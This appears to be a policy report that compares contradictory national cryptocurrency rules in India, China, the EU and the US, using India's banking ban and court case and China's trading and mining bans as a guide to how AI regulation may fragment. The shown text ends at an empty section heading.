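# What contradictory national crypto policies suggest about how AI regulation will fragment

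## The rules being compared and three ways they can turn out

Cryptocurrency regulation is the body of law on who may issue, trade, hold and create digital tokens such as bitcoin. Governments began writing it in the early 2010s, and their rules differ widely. China prohibits all crypto activity. El Salvador made bitcoin legal tender in 2021. The European Union licenses crypto companies under a single regulation. India still has no law governing crypto; its central bank cut the industry off from banks in 2018, but the Supreme Court later struck down the order. Some governments have also reversed their own policies. The Central African Republic made bitcoin legal tender in April 2022 and agreed to repeal the measure a year later.

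Lawmakers are now writing the first general rules for AI, and the record of crypto regulation is worth studying carefully as a guide to how that will go, because the two technologies are alike in three ways. Both cross borders easily. Kremer and Werbach (2022), in *The Global Challenge of Digital Asset Regulation*, point out that blockchains are global by nature while regulation starts at the national level or below. Similarly, a company can train an AI model in one country and sell it over the internet in a hundred others. Both also change faster than legislatures can respond. Kremer and Werbach report that the money in decentralised finance (lending and trading that software runs without a company in the middle) grew from $1 billion in early 2020 to $250 billion in late 2021. And neither fits within a single agency's remit. Eight US federal bodies had a role in overseeing crypto by 2022,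 and an AI system that screens job applicants can concern employment, privacy and consumer regulators at once. The comparison has limits, since a token is a financial asset and an AI model is not.

### What a token is, and why it has several legal names

A crypto token is an entry in a shared ledger called a blockchain. Many computers keep copies of the ledger and follow the same software rules for adding to it, so no bank has to keep the records. Whoever holds the secret key to a token can send it to anyone else. An exchange is a company that matches buyers with sellers, swaps tokens for ordinary money and usually holds its customers' tokens for them. An exchange needs a bank account to take in dollars or rupees, so governments can restrict exchanges through the banks even when they can't control the ledger.

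On Bitcoin, miners add new transactions to the ledger. Their specialised machines race to solve a numerical puzzle, and the miner who solves it first adds the next batch and collects newly created bitcoin plus fees. Mining uses a lot of electricity but needs little else from its location, so miners can go wherever power is cheap and officials are friendly.

A stablecoin is a token designed to hold a fixed value against a currency, usually the US dollar. Typically the issuer keeps a dollar's worth of safe assets, such as short-term government debt, for every token it sells. Stablecoins came to just under $290 billion in August 2025, in a crypto market of about $4 trillion, according to the Financial Stability Board's *Thematic Review on FSB Global Regulatory Framework for Crypto-asset Activities* (2025). (The Board coordinates the work of national financial authorities.)

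In 2022, according to Kremer and Werbach, American agencies classified the same token in four different ways. FinCEN, the Treasury's financial-crime bureau, treated virtual currency as money because its job is to catch money laundering. The tax authority treated it as property, so selling it at a profit produced a taxable gain. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures markets, called it a commodity. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees shares and other investments, suggested that most tokens fell under securities law.

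Most of these labels are compatible. Wheat, for example, is property to a tax inspector and a commodity to a futures trader. The dispute is over the label "security", because anyone who sells a security to the American public generally has to register the sale with the SEC and publish financial disclosures.

American courts usually use the Howey test, named after a 1946 Supreme Court case, to decide whether anything other than an obvious share or bond is a security. A deal is an "investment contract", and therefore a security, when a person invests money in a common enterprise with a reasonable expectation of profits from the efforts of others. A start-up's sale of tokens for a network it has not built yet meets every part of the test, because buyers put in money, share in the project's gains or losses, and profit only if the start-up delivers. Ten years later, the network may run with nobody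 in charge. Someone who buys the token then is betting on supply and demand rather than relying on the efforts of others.

The SEC and CFTC's *Application of the Federal Securities Laws to Certain Types of Crypto Assets* (2026) follows much the same reasoning. It sorts tokens into digital commodities, digital collectibles, digital tools, stablecoins and digital securities. Digital securities are securities by definition, and stablecoins may be, depending on their features. Tokens in the other three categories are not securities, although a seller can still offer them under a contract that is one. The sixteen examples of digital commodities include bitcoin, ether and XRP. Yet in 2022 the SEC was in court against Ripple, the company associated with XRP, over what the agency called unregistered securities sales. The two positions can coexist because the token and the contract are separate things,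 but an exchange deciding in 2022 whether to list XRP would have had trouble seeing it that way.

### The layers that governments regulate

"Is crypto legal in this country?" is usually a bad question, because a government makes several decisions about crypto and different officials make them.

| Layer | What the government decides | Who usually decides |
|---|---|---|
| Payments | Whether people may pay with tokens, and who may issue stablecoins | Central bank or legislature |
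| Trading | Whether an exchange needs a licence, and what it owes its customers | Securities or commodities regulator |
| Bank access | Whether banks may serve crypto businesses | Central bank or bank supervisor |
| Money laundering | Whether an exchange must identify customers and report suspicious transfers | Financial-crime agency |
| Tax | Whether a sale produces a taxable gain, and at what rate | Tax authority |
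| Mining | Whether miners may operate, and on whose electricity | Energy ministry or local government |

Türkiye shows why rules on payments and trading need to be classified separately. Its central bank banned payment with crypto tokens in April 2021. Three years later, a new law put exchanges under the country's capital markets regulator. Someone who looked at only one of these rules would classify Türkiye under either prohibition or regulation, depending on whether the rule covered payments or trading.

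The Financial Stability Board found the same unevenness when it rated jurisdictions separately on crypto activities in general and on stablecoins. By August 2025, 11 of 28 jurisdictions had finished a framework for crypto activities, but only 5 of 29 had finished one for stablecoins. (The extra jurisdiction is the United States, which the Board left out of the general ratings.) Chile, Indonesia and Türkiye had finished a general framework but had none for stablecoins. The Board also found that most jurisdictions start with rules against money laundering, then add protection for customers and markets, and only later address risks to the whole financial system.

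AI rules also come in layers. Duties on model developers apply to companies that train large general-purpose models, and may require them to test a model for dangerous abilities, publish a safety plan or report serious incidents. Rules on high-risk uses cover what somebody does with a system, such as sorting job applicants or scoring borrowers, and can bind the employer or bank as well as the developer. Labelling rules require whoever makes or publishes AI-generated pictures, sound or text to mark it, either visibly or in hidden data inside the file. Two countries could have identical labelling rules but completely different rules for developers.

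### Whiplash, and how rare it may be

Regulatory whiplash is a reversal, or a run of opposite signals, in one jurisdiction's policy on the same activity within a few years. The SEC's record on crypto is an example. The agency brought more than seventy crypto enforcement actions between 2013 and early 2022, by Kremer and Werbach's count. Baker Donelson's *A Potential Turning Point in Crypto Regulation* describes the 2026 interpretation as a shift that reflects the Trump administration's pro-crypto stance. Jenner & Block's *SEC and CFTC Issue Landmark Joint Interpretation on Crypto Asset Classification* notes that the agencies could modify the interpretation under a future administration unless Congress legislates.

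Still, dramatic reversals can give a wrong idea of how often regulators reverse. In American law, the complaint about regulatory whiplash comes largely from Justice Neil Gorsuch, who used it against *Chevron*, the doctrine under which courts deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The standard example is net neutrality. The Federal Communications Commission changed course four times in fifteen years on how heavily it could regulate internet carriers, following changes of president. *Regulatory Settlement, Stare Decisis, and Loper Bright* (Bressman and Stack, 2025) examined regulations that the federal appeals court in Washington had upheld under *Chevron* between 2004 and 2024, to see how often the agency later adopted the opposite reading of the law. This happened after three of the 96 decisions, including the one on net neutrality, according to Vanderbilt Law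 School's *The Myth of Regulatory Whiplash*.

That 3 percent figure does not apply directly to crypto. Bressman and Stack counted formal rules that had gone through public comment and survived a lawsuit, whereas the SEC made much of its crypto policy through enforcement cases and staff statements, which an agency can drop far more easily. If anything, their result suggests that abrupt reversals are more likely where policy rests on something less than a formal rule or a statute.

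### Tests for convergence, arbitrage and paralysis

Whiplash describes changes in one government's policy over time. The outcomes that matter to a business working in several countries are convergence, arbitrage and paralysis. Each needs a test that gives the same answer when two people apply it separately.

A standard definition of convergence in political science, from Knill's *Introduction* (2005), is any increase, over a given period, in the similarity of some characteristic of a policy across a set of jurisdictions. *Causes and conditions of cross-national policy convergence* (Holzinger and Knill, 2005) measures convergence as a fall in the standard deviation, the usual statistic for spread, between two dates. It compares the policies governments adopt and leaves out their effects, because effects depend on too many other things.

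Comparing adopted texts is sensible, though two countries with identical laws and very different enforcement will count as having converged. Growing similarity is too weak a standard for a business, because two rulebooks that used to differ on 80 percent of their duties and now differ on 60 percent still require two compliance departments. In this report, jurisdictions have converged when they have adopted rules similar enough that one compliance programme largely satisfies them all. The test is to list the duties in the enacted texts for one layer and count how many match. Three-quarters is a reasonable but arbitrary threshold, and fixing it beforehand prevents anyone from moving it to suit the cases.

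Counting finished frameworks doesn't show whether their rules are alike. Among the 11 jurisdictions that the Financial Stability Board rated as having finished their frameworks for crypto activities, Japan put exchanges under its payments law, Hong Kong modelled its rules on those for securities firms, and the European Union wrote a new set of rules.

Arbitrage here means moving a business, a legal entity or a transaction to a jurisdiction with lighter or clearer rules. Lawyers use the word more broadly. *Tech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and Limits* (Pollman, 2019) also applies it to a company that stays at home and redesigns its product to fall into a more lenient legal category. A developer who reworks a token to escape the Howey test fits that broader meaning, but is excluded here because nothing crosses a border.

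A gap between two countries' rules doesn't by itself show arbitrage. Pollman asks why so many gaps don't produce more of it, and part of her answer is that laws come in a bundle with investors, skilled workers and reputation. A company that leaves a strict regulator may have to leave those too. The test is therefore whether licences, staff, trading volume or mining machines measurably leave one place after a rule changes and turn up in another. The measurement has to allow for changes in the whole market, and it helps to record exactly what moved. Ahead of Europe's new privacy law in 2018, Facebook changed its terms so that its US headquarters, instead of its Irish office, would handle the data of 1.5 billion users. This moved a legal relationship across the Atlantic without requiring any engineers to move.

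Paralysis is a lasting failure to adopt a governing law although officials agree that the present position is unsatisfactory. A country counts as being in paralysis if it still has no law three years after a government committee or working group calls for one. The European Union provides a rough benchmark, since its crypto regulation went from proposal in September 2020 to adoption in May 2023, even with 27 member states involved. In the United States, a presidential working group asked Congress for a stablecoin law in November 2021, and Congress passed one in July 2025. Under a three-year threshold, the country was in paralysis on that layer for about eight months, but under a four-year threshold it never was, so the result depends heavily on the threshold chosen.

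A bill does not end the wait for a rule until it passes. On trading, Senate Republicans merged two committees' work into a new text of the Digital Asset Market Clarity Act on July 22, 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Senate Republicans Release Updated Crypto Market Structure Text* (2026). But Steptoe's *Clarity Delayed* described a series of congressional delays and only a limited path to passage that September.

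One outcome can also lead to another. Holzinger and Knill list regulatory competition among the causes of convergence. Companies threaten to leave, governments relax their rules to keep them, and the rules end up alike.

### One invented country

Veldria is an imaginary country with cheap hydropower and three neighbours. In year one, its energy ministry offers miners a discount on electricity. In year three, after a dry winter, it bans them. This reversal is whiplash on the mining layer. Over the next twelve months, Veldria's share of the world's mining power falls from 10 percent to 1, while the share of a neighbour with no ban rises from 2 percent to 9. Because these are shares of a world total, a general slump in mining cannot explain the changes. The neighbour's gain of seven points, compared with Veldria's loss of nine, is good evidence of arbitrage.

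The money-laundering rules turn out differently. All three neighbours impose the same ten duties on exchanges. Veldria's old law contained three of them and its new one, from year four, contains nine, which is more than the required three-quarters. One duty requires an exchange to pass on the customer's identity with any transfer above a threshold, which the neighbours set at $500, $1,000 and $1,500. When Veldria cuts its threshold from $10,000 to $1,000, the standard deviation across the four countries falls from about $3,900 to about $350, and the average falls from $3,250 to $1,000. A lower threshold covers more transfers, so the group has converged on a stricter rule.

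In year one, a finance ministry committee recommends licences for trading exchanges. Ministers welcome the report, two bills lapse, and Veldria still has no law in year five, so it has been in paralysis on the trading layer since year four. Suppose parliament passes a law in year six, but only four of its ten licensing duties match the neighbours'. The paralysis is over, but an exchange licensed in a neighbouring country will still have to build a second compliance programme before it can serve a Veldrian customer.

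## India's banking ban, its defeat in court and the missing law

Indian officials have tried to cut crypto off from the banks, drafted one law to license it and another to ban it, and taxed its profits at 30 percent. India still has no statute governing who may run a crypto exchange. The Reserve Bank of India, the central bank and supervisor of the country's commercial banks, acted first.

### The circular of April 2018

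The Reserve Bank warned the public about "virtual currencies", its name for crypto tokens, in December 2013 and twice more in 2017. On 6 April 2018 it went further and issued a four-paragraph circular. Three Supreme Court judges later struck the circular down. Their judgment, *Internet And Mobile Association Of India v. Reserve Bank Of India*, written by Ramasubramanian (2020), reproduces it in full.

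The Reserve Bank issued the circular under three statutes. The Banking Regulation Act of 1949 lets it bar banks from particular classes of transaction. The Reserve Bank of India Act of 1934 lets it direct finance companies that are not banks. The Payment and Settlement Systems Act of 2007 lets it set policy for payment systems and instruct their participants. None of these acts put crypto exchanges under its supervision, so the circular applied only to firms the Reserve Bank already regulated.

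Those firms could no longer deal in tokens or help anyone else do so. The circular listed the forbidden services: maintaining accounts, registering, trading, settling, clearing, lending against tokens, accepting tokens as collateral, opening accounts for exchanges, and moving money connected with a purchase or sale. The ban on new business took effect at once, and banks that already had such customers had three months to drop them.

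The circular used bank accounts as a chokepoint, an essential service through which a government can control an activity. Nigeria's central bank did the same in 2021. Indians who already held bitcoin could still swap it for another token or spend it at the few restaurants that accepted it, but exchanges collected their commissions in rupees and so needed bank accounts. Three of the affected exchanges together had about 1.7 million verified users, held some 13.65 billion rupees of their money and handled around 50 billion rupees of trades a month. Some exchanges kept operating by matching buyers with sellers, who paid each other directly while the exchange held the tokens until the money arrived.

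### What the Supreme Court decided

A trade body for internet companies challenged the circular, as did a group of exchanges and traders. Dewan and Naik, lawyers who worked on the petitioners' case, describe its two main arguments in *Let's Trade Crypto*. The first was that tokens are commodities, so a central bank has no power over them. The second was that even if the bank had that power, it had used it disproportionately.

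The petitioners lost their argument that the Reserve Bank lacked the power to impose the ban. The judges held that something that works as money in some circumstances can fall within the Reserve Bank's remit even if it is not legal tender. They also accepted that the Reserve Bank may act pre-emptively, and found that it had not acted carelessly because it had been studying the subject for almost five years.

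That left the constitutional right to carry on a trade or business, which the Indian state may reasonably restrict in the public interest. Ramasubramanian found that hobbyists had no claim, since a hobby is not a trade, and that professional traders had a weak one, because they could still deal in tokens without a bank. But the circular had "almost wiped" the exchanges off India's industrial map, so it had to pass proportionality review, in which a court asks whether a measure restricts a right more than its purpose justifies.

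In the review, Indian courts ask whether the measure has a proper purpose, whether it is rationally connected to that purpose, whether a less intrusive measure would have achieved it, and whether the aim is important enough to justify the damage to the right.

The Reserve Bank did badly on the third question, though less badly than summaries of the case tend to suggest. The judges found that it had obviously not considered alternatives before issuing the circular. In August 2019, during the case, they ordered it to answer the petitioners' points one by one. It replied in September, explaining why each safeguard proposed by one exchange might not be enough. The judges declined to examine those answers closely. The Reserve Bank had therefore partly corrected this failure by the time of the ruling, and its defeat rested more on other grounds.

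One reason the Reserve Bank lost was that it had not demonstrated any harm. It did not allege that any bank or finance company had lost money by serving an exchange. The judges cited a 2013 ruling about hotels and restaurants in Maharashtra and said there should have been at least some empirical data on the damage. Another reason was that crypto remained legal. The Reserve Bank had insisted throughout that it had not banned crypto, which meant it had crippled lawful businesses in which it had found nothing wrong.

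In paragraph 6.173 of the judgment, the court also cited the government's own indecision. A committee of senior officials, set up in November 2017, first drafted a Crypto-token Regulation Bill that would have allowed trading on recognised exchanges. Its members thought then that a ban might be too extreme. In February 2019 the same committee recommended an official digital rupee and a total ban on mining, holding, selling or using private cryptocurrency. The judges noted that the government had been unable to decide despite these two bills, "both of which advocated exactly opposite positions", and concluded that they could not call the circular proportionate in such circumstances. They set it aside on 4 March 2020.

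### Did the judges take over the regulator's job?

Malvika Kalra, a Supreme Court advocate, thinks they did. In Bar and Bench's *The Cryptocurrency Judgment*, she complains that the court set out the four questions but did not apply them, relying instead on a demand for data borrowed from the Maharashtra case. In her view, the circular satisfies all four. She argues that it protected the monetary system by cutting the link that carried the risk, and that it was already milder than a ban on crypto. She adds that the Reserve Bank had considered and rejected other options, such as an investor protection fund.

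She is right about the method, since the judges never work through the questions in order. Her point about alternatives is weaker, because the Reserve Bank gave its detailed answers only when the court told it to, seventeen months after the circular. Her best argument is that the court granted the power to act pre-emptively and then asked for evidence of damage, though a regulator that has to show damage first can't really pre-empt it. The best reply is that the judges wanted only "some semblance" of harm, and banks had served exchanges for years without causing any. That reply works for crypto in 2018, but it would work much less well for a risk that might materialise only once and do serious damage.

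A later case helps show how far the ruling reaches. In 2020 Akshay Patel, who ran a trading firm, arranged to broker a sale of protective medical equipment from a supplier in China to a buyer in the United States. India had banned exports of such equipment because of the pandemic. A Reserve Bank rule also stopped Indian firms from brokering trades between two foreign countries in any goods that India did not allow to be imported or exported. Patel objected that his masks and gloves would never enter India, so blocking the deal would not preserve supplies for Indian hospitals.

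Patel lost in December 2021. In *Akshay N Patel v. Reserve Bank of India*, Justice Chandrachud took the four questions one at a time, much as Kalra had wanted. He reasoned that India might otherwise have been able to buy the brokered goods, and that the deal would have used India's foreign exchange to send them elsewhere. He did not require proof of a measured loss. He also warned that constitutional rights must not become "a weapon in the arsenal of private businesses" against regulation in the public interest.

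Chandrachud quotes paragraph 6.173 of the crypto ruling at length and treats it as good law, despite reaching a different outcome. The two outcomes are consistent if what mattered was whether the Reserve Bank was carrying out government policy. In Patel's case the government had already banned the exports, and the Reserve Bank's rule followed the government's trade policy, as earlier versions had done for twenty years. In 2018 the government had no settled policy on crypto for the Reserve Bank to follow. Other differences may have mattered too. There was a pandemic in 2020, and Patel could still broker other goods, whereas the exchanges stood to lose their whole business.

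Dewan and Naik read the crypto ruling as requiring authorities to have reliable data before they make policy decisions. That reading is too broad after Patel's case. It seems safer to conclude that an Indian regulator needs evidence of harm to restrict a lawful business on its own initiative, but less evidence to carry out a decision the government has already made.

### A ban bill that never arrived, and a tax that did

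The ruling legally allowed banks to serve crypto customers again, but many stayed wary. Some were still citing the overturned circular to customers a year later, and in May 2021 the Reserve Bank had to tell them to stop. In the same notice, it reminded banks to keep up their usual checks on customers and gave them little encouragement to serve crypto customers.

The government, meanwhile, seemed to be planning a ban. Parliament's agenda for early 2021 listed a Cryptocurrency and Regulation of Official Digital Currency Bill, which was to prohibit all private cryptocurrencies, with some exceptions to promote the underlying technology. The bill was listed again for the winter session, but the government never introduced it.

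The February 2022 budget introduced a tax instead. Since that April, anyone who sells a crypto token at a profit has owed 30 percent of the gain. The seller can deduct only what the token cost, and cannot set a loss on one token against a gain on another. Someone who makes 100,000 rupees on bitcoin and loses 100,000 on ether therefore owes 30,000 rupees in tax despite making no money overall.

Since July 2022, a second charge has required the buyer or the exchange in most sales to hold back 1 percent of the price and pass it to the tax authority. The seller can later claim this advance payment back or count it towards the year's tax. It is a nuisance for somebody who sells once a year, but close to prohibitive for an active trader, because it applies to the whole sale price rather than the profit. If a trader keeps reinvesting what is left and prices don't move, the tax authority holds about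 half of the original money after 69 sales. Professional traders who supply a market with buy and sell offers can make that many trades in a morning, and may earn a small fraction of 1 percent on each.

The Esya Centre, a think tank in Delhi, estimated in *Virtual Digital Asset Tax Architecture in India* (2023) that Indian exchanges lost 81 percent of their trading volume in the three and a half months after the 1 percent deduction began. It also estimated that about $3.85 billion of trading and about 1.7 million users moved from Indian to foreign exchanges between February and October 2022.

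Whether this counts as arbitrage depends on how much of the lost trading moved abroad. Crypto prices crashed worldwide in the spring of 2022, which would have reduced trading in India under any tax, so the estimate that starts in February should be treated with caution. The fall after 1 July is better evidence, because bitcoin cost roughly $19,000 at both the start and end of that period, so a price crash can't explain it. The estimate of how much trading went abroad is less certain than the fall itself, because foreign exchanges don't publish how much their Indian customers trade. Some traders may have stopped altogether. I would be surprised if most did, given how little effort it takes to open an account on a foreign exchange, but the volume figures alone can't show how many stopped.

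Mostly transactions moved abroad. The customers stayed in India and still owed Indian tax on their profits, but on a foreign platform nobody was likely to withhold the 1 percent or report the sale. The government responded through its anti-money-laundering rules, which it had extended to crypto businesses in March 2023 in line with international standards. In December 2023 its financial intelligence unit sent notices to nine foreign exchanges, including Binance, the world's largest, and asked for their websites to be blocked in India. Binance later paid a fine and registered. India could therefore make a foreign exchange identify its customers, but this registration is not a licence and sets no rules on how an exchange must safeguard customers' tokens.

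### Three positions in 2025 and 2026

In September 2025, the Reuters article *India resists full crypto framework, fears systemic risks, document shows* described a government paper that set out the finance ministry's objections to both regulating and banning crypto. According to the paper, regulation would give crypto "legitimacy" and might let the industry grow until its failure could hurt the wider financial system. A ban would deal with speculation on exchanges but would not stop people from sending tokens directly to one another. The paper leaned towards leaving things as they were.

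The Reserve Bank still wants prohibition. Deccan Chronicle's *RBI Warns Parliament Panel on Crypto as Economic Threat* (2026), citing people aware of the discussions, reports that the bank told Parliament's finance committee in July 2026 that crypto threatens an emerging economy like India's and should not be legalised at this stage. Free Press Journal's *RBI Opposes Legalising Crypto, Flags Risks To Financial Stability* reports it as saying that crypto should "remain prohibited", but that wording is misleading because India has never prohibited crypto. The bank also named China and Qatar as countries with bans and Europe as a place that allows crypto under strict rules, according to Punjabi Jagran's *ਕ੍ਰਿਪਟੋਕਰੰਸੀ 'ਤੇ ਲੱਗ ਜਾਵੇਗਾ ਬੈਨ !* (2026).

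Later that month the committee reported on a bill to merge India's securities laws into a single code. According to ANI's *Parliament Panel* (2026), a share recorded on a blockchain would still count as a share under the code, but a token like bitcoin, which is neither a security nor a derivative, might fall outside it. The ministry told the committee that adding such tokens might not be appropriate at this stage, and that any framework would need "significant international and domestic coordination". The committee did not propose a text, and recommended wider consultation among regulators and departments before any move to bring crypto under the code. EconoTimes' *India's Crypto Industry Creates Self-Regulatory Body After July Panel Report* describes the July report as urging study of a statutory framework.

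In September the ministry went further and told the committee that it opposed regulating crypto. It preferred to promote the Reserve Bank's own digital currency, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre opposes cryptocurrency regulation over investor risks* (2026). The committee had by then been studying crypto for a year. Hindustan Times' *House panel might consider recommending measures for cryptocurrency monitoring* (2026) reported in early October that the committee had held eight meetings and that its likely recommendations had narrowed to better technology for tracking transactions and more blockchain expertise. Business Standard's *Parliamentary panel may recommend govt for action on monitoring crypto* (2026) said that a report to the Speaker of the lower house was being prepared.

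After the new parliamentary year began, the Speaker reconstituted the committee under the same chairman, and on 24 October it published its programme for 2026–27. The programme's 46 subjects include "Virtual digital assets and the way forward", according to IANS's *Parliamentary panel on Finance selects 46 subjects* (2026). Five days later, EconoTimes reported that the crypto industry had set up a self-regulatory body, chaired by a former senior civil servant and with a former Reserve Bank adviser among its members. Such a body can set standards for companies that join, but it cannot license anyone or bind companies that stay out.

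### Why nobody settles it

A veto player is a person or body whose agreement is needed to change policy. India has fewer veto players than the account so far might suggest, but several other bodies can obstruct a change without a formal veto.

| Body | How it can block | Why it cannot settle the matter |
|---|---|---|
| Reserve Bank | Advises against legalisation; its attitude makes banks cautious | Has no power to outlaw crypto, and lost in court when it acted alone |
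| Supreme Court | Strikes down disproportionate measures | Rules on the cases brought to it and does not write licensing laws |
| Finance ministry | Declines to bring forward a bill | Needs the cabinet and Parliament to pass one |
| Parliamentary finance committee | Can advise delay, which gives the ministry a reason to wait | Its recommendations do not bind the government |

The present arrangement lasts because the Reserve Bank and the exchanges want opposite changes. The Reserve Bank would most like a ban and least like a licensing law, and the exchanges would rank these the other way round. Each side prefers the present arrangement to the other's proposal, so a minister who moves either way makes a determined opponent, while one who does nothing only mildly displeases both.

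The 2020 ruling made this harder to escape. Before the ruling, the Reserve Bank could hope to get most of what it wanted from a ban by issuing a circular, without waiting for Parliament. Now it would need evidence that crypto had harmed the firms it supervises, or a government decision it could claim to be carrying out. The government has not made such a decision, and evidence of harm is less likely to appear while banks avoid crypto business and the tax limits domestic trading.

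A cabinet with a majority in Parliament has the formal power to end the impasse by passing a law that either licenses exchanges or bans crypto, and no statute requires the Reserve Bank's consent. Ministers are probably reluctant because they could be blamed for either choice. If they license exchanges and a large one fails, customers will say that the government vouched for it. If they ban crypto and trading carries on through private transfers, they will have passed a law that visibly doesn't work. Doing neither brings in some tax and leaves it unclear who is responsible. Ministers can also justify waiting by appealing to international coordination, because no one can say when there has been enough of it.

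By the three-year test, India has been in paralysis on the trading layer since February 2022, three years after the committee of officials called for a law. The label is an imperfect fit because not all officials seem dissatisfied. The Reserve Bank plainly is, but in September 2026 the finance ministry seemed to prefer having no law. A deadlocked government may legislate once its agencies compromise, but one that prefers having no law will probably need a shock first, such as the collapse of a large exchange or losses at a bank.

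## What China's bans stopped and what they moved elsewhere

Unlike India's central bank, China's never had to worry about losing in court. The Supreme People's Court was one of the ten bodies that signed the September 2021 notice outlawing crypto businesses. China has steadily tightened its policy on trading since 2013, and each new measure targeted businesses that had survived the previous one, often by moving abroad.

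### From a warning about bitcoin to a ban on business

The People's Bank of China (the central bank) and four other departments issued the first notice in December 2013. It classed bitcoin as a virtual commodity that nobody should use as money, as officials recalled in GMT8 Press' *Officials from the People's Bank of China* (2026). It also barred banks and payment companies from trading bitcoin or serving customers who traded it. Exchanges stayed legal, and individuals could buy bitcoin at their own risk.

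By 2017 Chinese start-ups were raising money by selling newly created tokens to the public, a practice the 2013 notice did not cover. That September, seven agencies led by the central bank declared these sales illegal fundraising and ordered the sellers to return the money. They also barred trading platforms from swapping tokens for yuan or other tokens. The big exchanges closed their mainland business or moved abroad, but Chinese customers could still reach them online.

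In 2021, the People's Bank of China's *Notice on Further Preventing and Resolving the Risks of Virtual Currency Trading* made it illegal for overseas exchanges, including those that had left China, to serve Chinese residents over the internet. Beijing can't easily punish a company in the Seychelles, so the notice also made an exchange's staff in China liable, along with anyone who knowingly supplied it with advertising, payment or technical support. It classed all other crypto business as an "illegal financial activity" too. The notice did not make owning tokens a crime, but if a purchase offends "public order and good morals", the contract is invalid and the investor must bear any loss.

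China's policy on mining was less consistent than its policy on trading, which it never reversed. Some provinces in central and western China had encouraged mining, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. In April 2019 the National Development and Reform Commission, the national economic planning agency, put mining on a draft list of industries to phase out, then dropped it from the final version that November. Officials began closing mines in March 2021, starting with Inner Mongolia, according to TechNode's *Chinese government pledges to eliminate crypto mining* (2022). That September the commission and ten other bodies banned new mines and ordered existing ones to close.

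The agency's stated reasons were energy use, carbon emissions and mining's small contribution to the economy. It also used the ban to assess how well local governments were saving energy, according to Xinhua's *China to tighten clampdown on virtual currency mining* (2021). This gave local officials who liked the revenue from mining a reason to give it up. In November the Communist Party expelled a former senior official in Jiangxi province who had supported mining, Forkast reported.

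### What Notice No. 42 changed

On 6 February 2026 the central bank and seven other bodies replaced the 2021 trading notice with Notice No. 42. It repeats most of the old notice, including the mining ban, but adds rules for activity outside mainland China.

Under the 2021 notice, a founder in Shanghai could set up a company in the Cayman Islands and issue tokens there. The notice banned selling tokens to raise money but didn't clearly cover sales abroad, and enforcement concentrated on the mainland, according to Liao, Xia and colleagues at the law firm Han Kun. Notice No. 42 bars mainland entities, and any offshore entities they control, from issuing tokens abroad without approval. It doesn't define control, but Liao and colleagues expect regulators to look beyond shareholdings to who runs a project. They also point out that the ban no longer depends on raising money, so it could cover tokens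 given to employees as a bonus.

The notice also bars anyone, Chinese or foreign, from issuing a yuan stablecoin outside China without approval. According to the law firm Reed Smith, regulators justified this by saying that stablecoins already perform some functions of money and so affect monetary sovereignty. Beijing would probably struggle to enforce the rule against a foreign issuer with no staff or assets in China.

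These bans come with one new permission. Tokenizing a real-world asset means issuing tokens that give their holders a claim on something like rent or loan repayments. Yang, Ge and colleagues observe that the 2021 notice did not mention the practice. Promoters took an interest in it. Notice No. 42 prohibits it on the mainland except on officially approved infrastructure. But a mainland company that owns warehouses, for example, may now arrange for tokens backed by the rents to be issued in Hong Kong if it first files with the China Securities Regulatory Commission.

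Lawyers disagree about how much this loosens the rules. Fangda Partners calls it a relaxation, partly because regulators used to discourage the overseas arms of Chinese financial groups from doing such work and now expressly allow it. The firm also says that the filing procedure covers only tokens resembling asset-backed securities, and that the requirements for tokens structured as foreign debt or in other ways are still unclear.

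Sources also disagree about services from abroad. *Virtual Currency Business Faces a New Round of Sweeping Crackdowns* (Xie, Zhang and Li, 2026) lists the ban on serving mainland customers from overseas as a new provision. The 2021 notice already covered exchanges, but the ban now applies to any overseas provider. Liao and colleagues think the wording may leave room for some stablecoin payment services because it prohibits only the "illegal" provision of services, but that one adjective is weak support for their reading.

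### How researchers locate hidden miners

The best measurements of what the bans did come from mining, although none is direct. Hashrate is the number of guesses mining machines make each second at bitcoin's numerical puzzle, usually measured in exahashes per second (EH/s). One EH/s is a billion billion guesses per second. Analysts can estimate the world total from the public ledger, but the ledger doesn't record where the machines are.

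To locate miners, the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance used data from mining pools, groups of miners who combine their computing power and share the rewards. Three or four pools, which together had about a third of world hashrate, reported which countries their members' internet addresses came from. The Centre then assumed that all other miners were spread across countries in the same way. The Centre's *Methodology* acknowledges that miners can disguise their addresses by routing traffic through another country.

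Hashrate Index, a data service owned by the mining company Luxor, combines pool data with data on machine sales and mining software use (Hashrate Index, *Top 10 Bitcoin Mining Countries of 2026*, 2026). Its estimates therefore depend less on internet addresses but are harder for outsiders to check.

| Date | China's share of world hashrate | China's hashrate (EH/s) | Estimate from |
|---|---|---|---|
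| July–August 2021 | about 0% | about 0 | Cambridge |
| September 2021 | 22.3% | 30 | Cambridge |
| January 2022 | 21.1% | 40 | Cambridge |
| October 2025 | 14.1% | 145 | Hashrate Index |
| January 2026 | 11.7% | 125 | Hashrate Index |
| June 2026 | 12.2% | 115 | Hashrate Index |

China had about half of the world's hashrate before the crackdown, according to The Block's *New data confirm that many Bitcoin miners kept operating in China*. Much of that switched off. World hashrate fell to 57 EH/s on 27 June 2021 and took until late December to return to 194 EH/s, nearly its earlier level. Miners disguising their addresses can't explain the fall, because their machines would still count towards the world total.

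The zero in July and August is much less believable. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance doubted in *Bitcoin mining* (2022) that miners could have built so many hidden sites in a month. It thought it more likely that many had kept running behind foreign addresses.

As a rough check, the Centre's figures imply a world total of about 121 EH/s in August and 137 in September, a rise of 16 EH/s, while China's reported hashrate rose by 30. If the Chinese machines had all been off in August, the rest of the world would have had to lose about 14 EH/s in September, just when miners were hurrying to install machines abroad. More likely, at least 14 EH/s of Chinese mining, or about 12 percent of the world total, was already running in August under foreign addresses.

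The figures since then come from a different method, so the fall from 21 percent to 14 percent may not be exact. China's share fell even though its estimated hashrate more than tripled between January 2022 and October 2025. Its electricity use will have grown less than its hashrate, because newer machines make more guesses per unit of power.

Reports of later crackdowns need similar care. In December 2025, after global hashrate fell by 100 EH/s in a day, a former co-chair of Canaan, which makes mining machines, estimated that at least 400,000 machines had shut down in China. TheEnergyMag's *Bitcoin Network Shrugs off China Crackdown* (2025) found that the steepest falls were at North American pools, during a cold snap when American miners were cutting their power use. By 18 December only one large pool was still well down, by about 20 EH/s. *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (Philpot, 2026)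 repeats the figure of 400,000 machines but lowers its estimate of China's hashrate by only 20 EH/s, which fits the pool data much better.

### Where the machines went, and their reception

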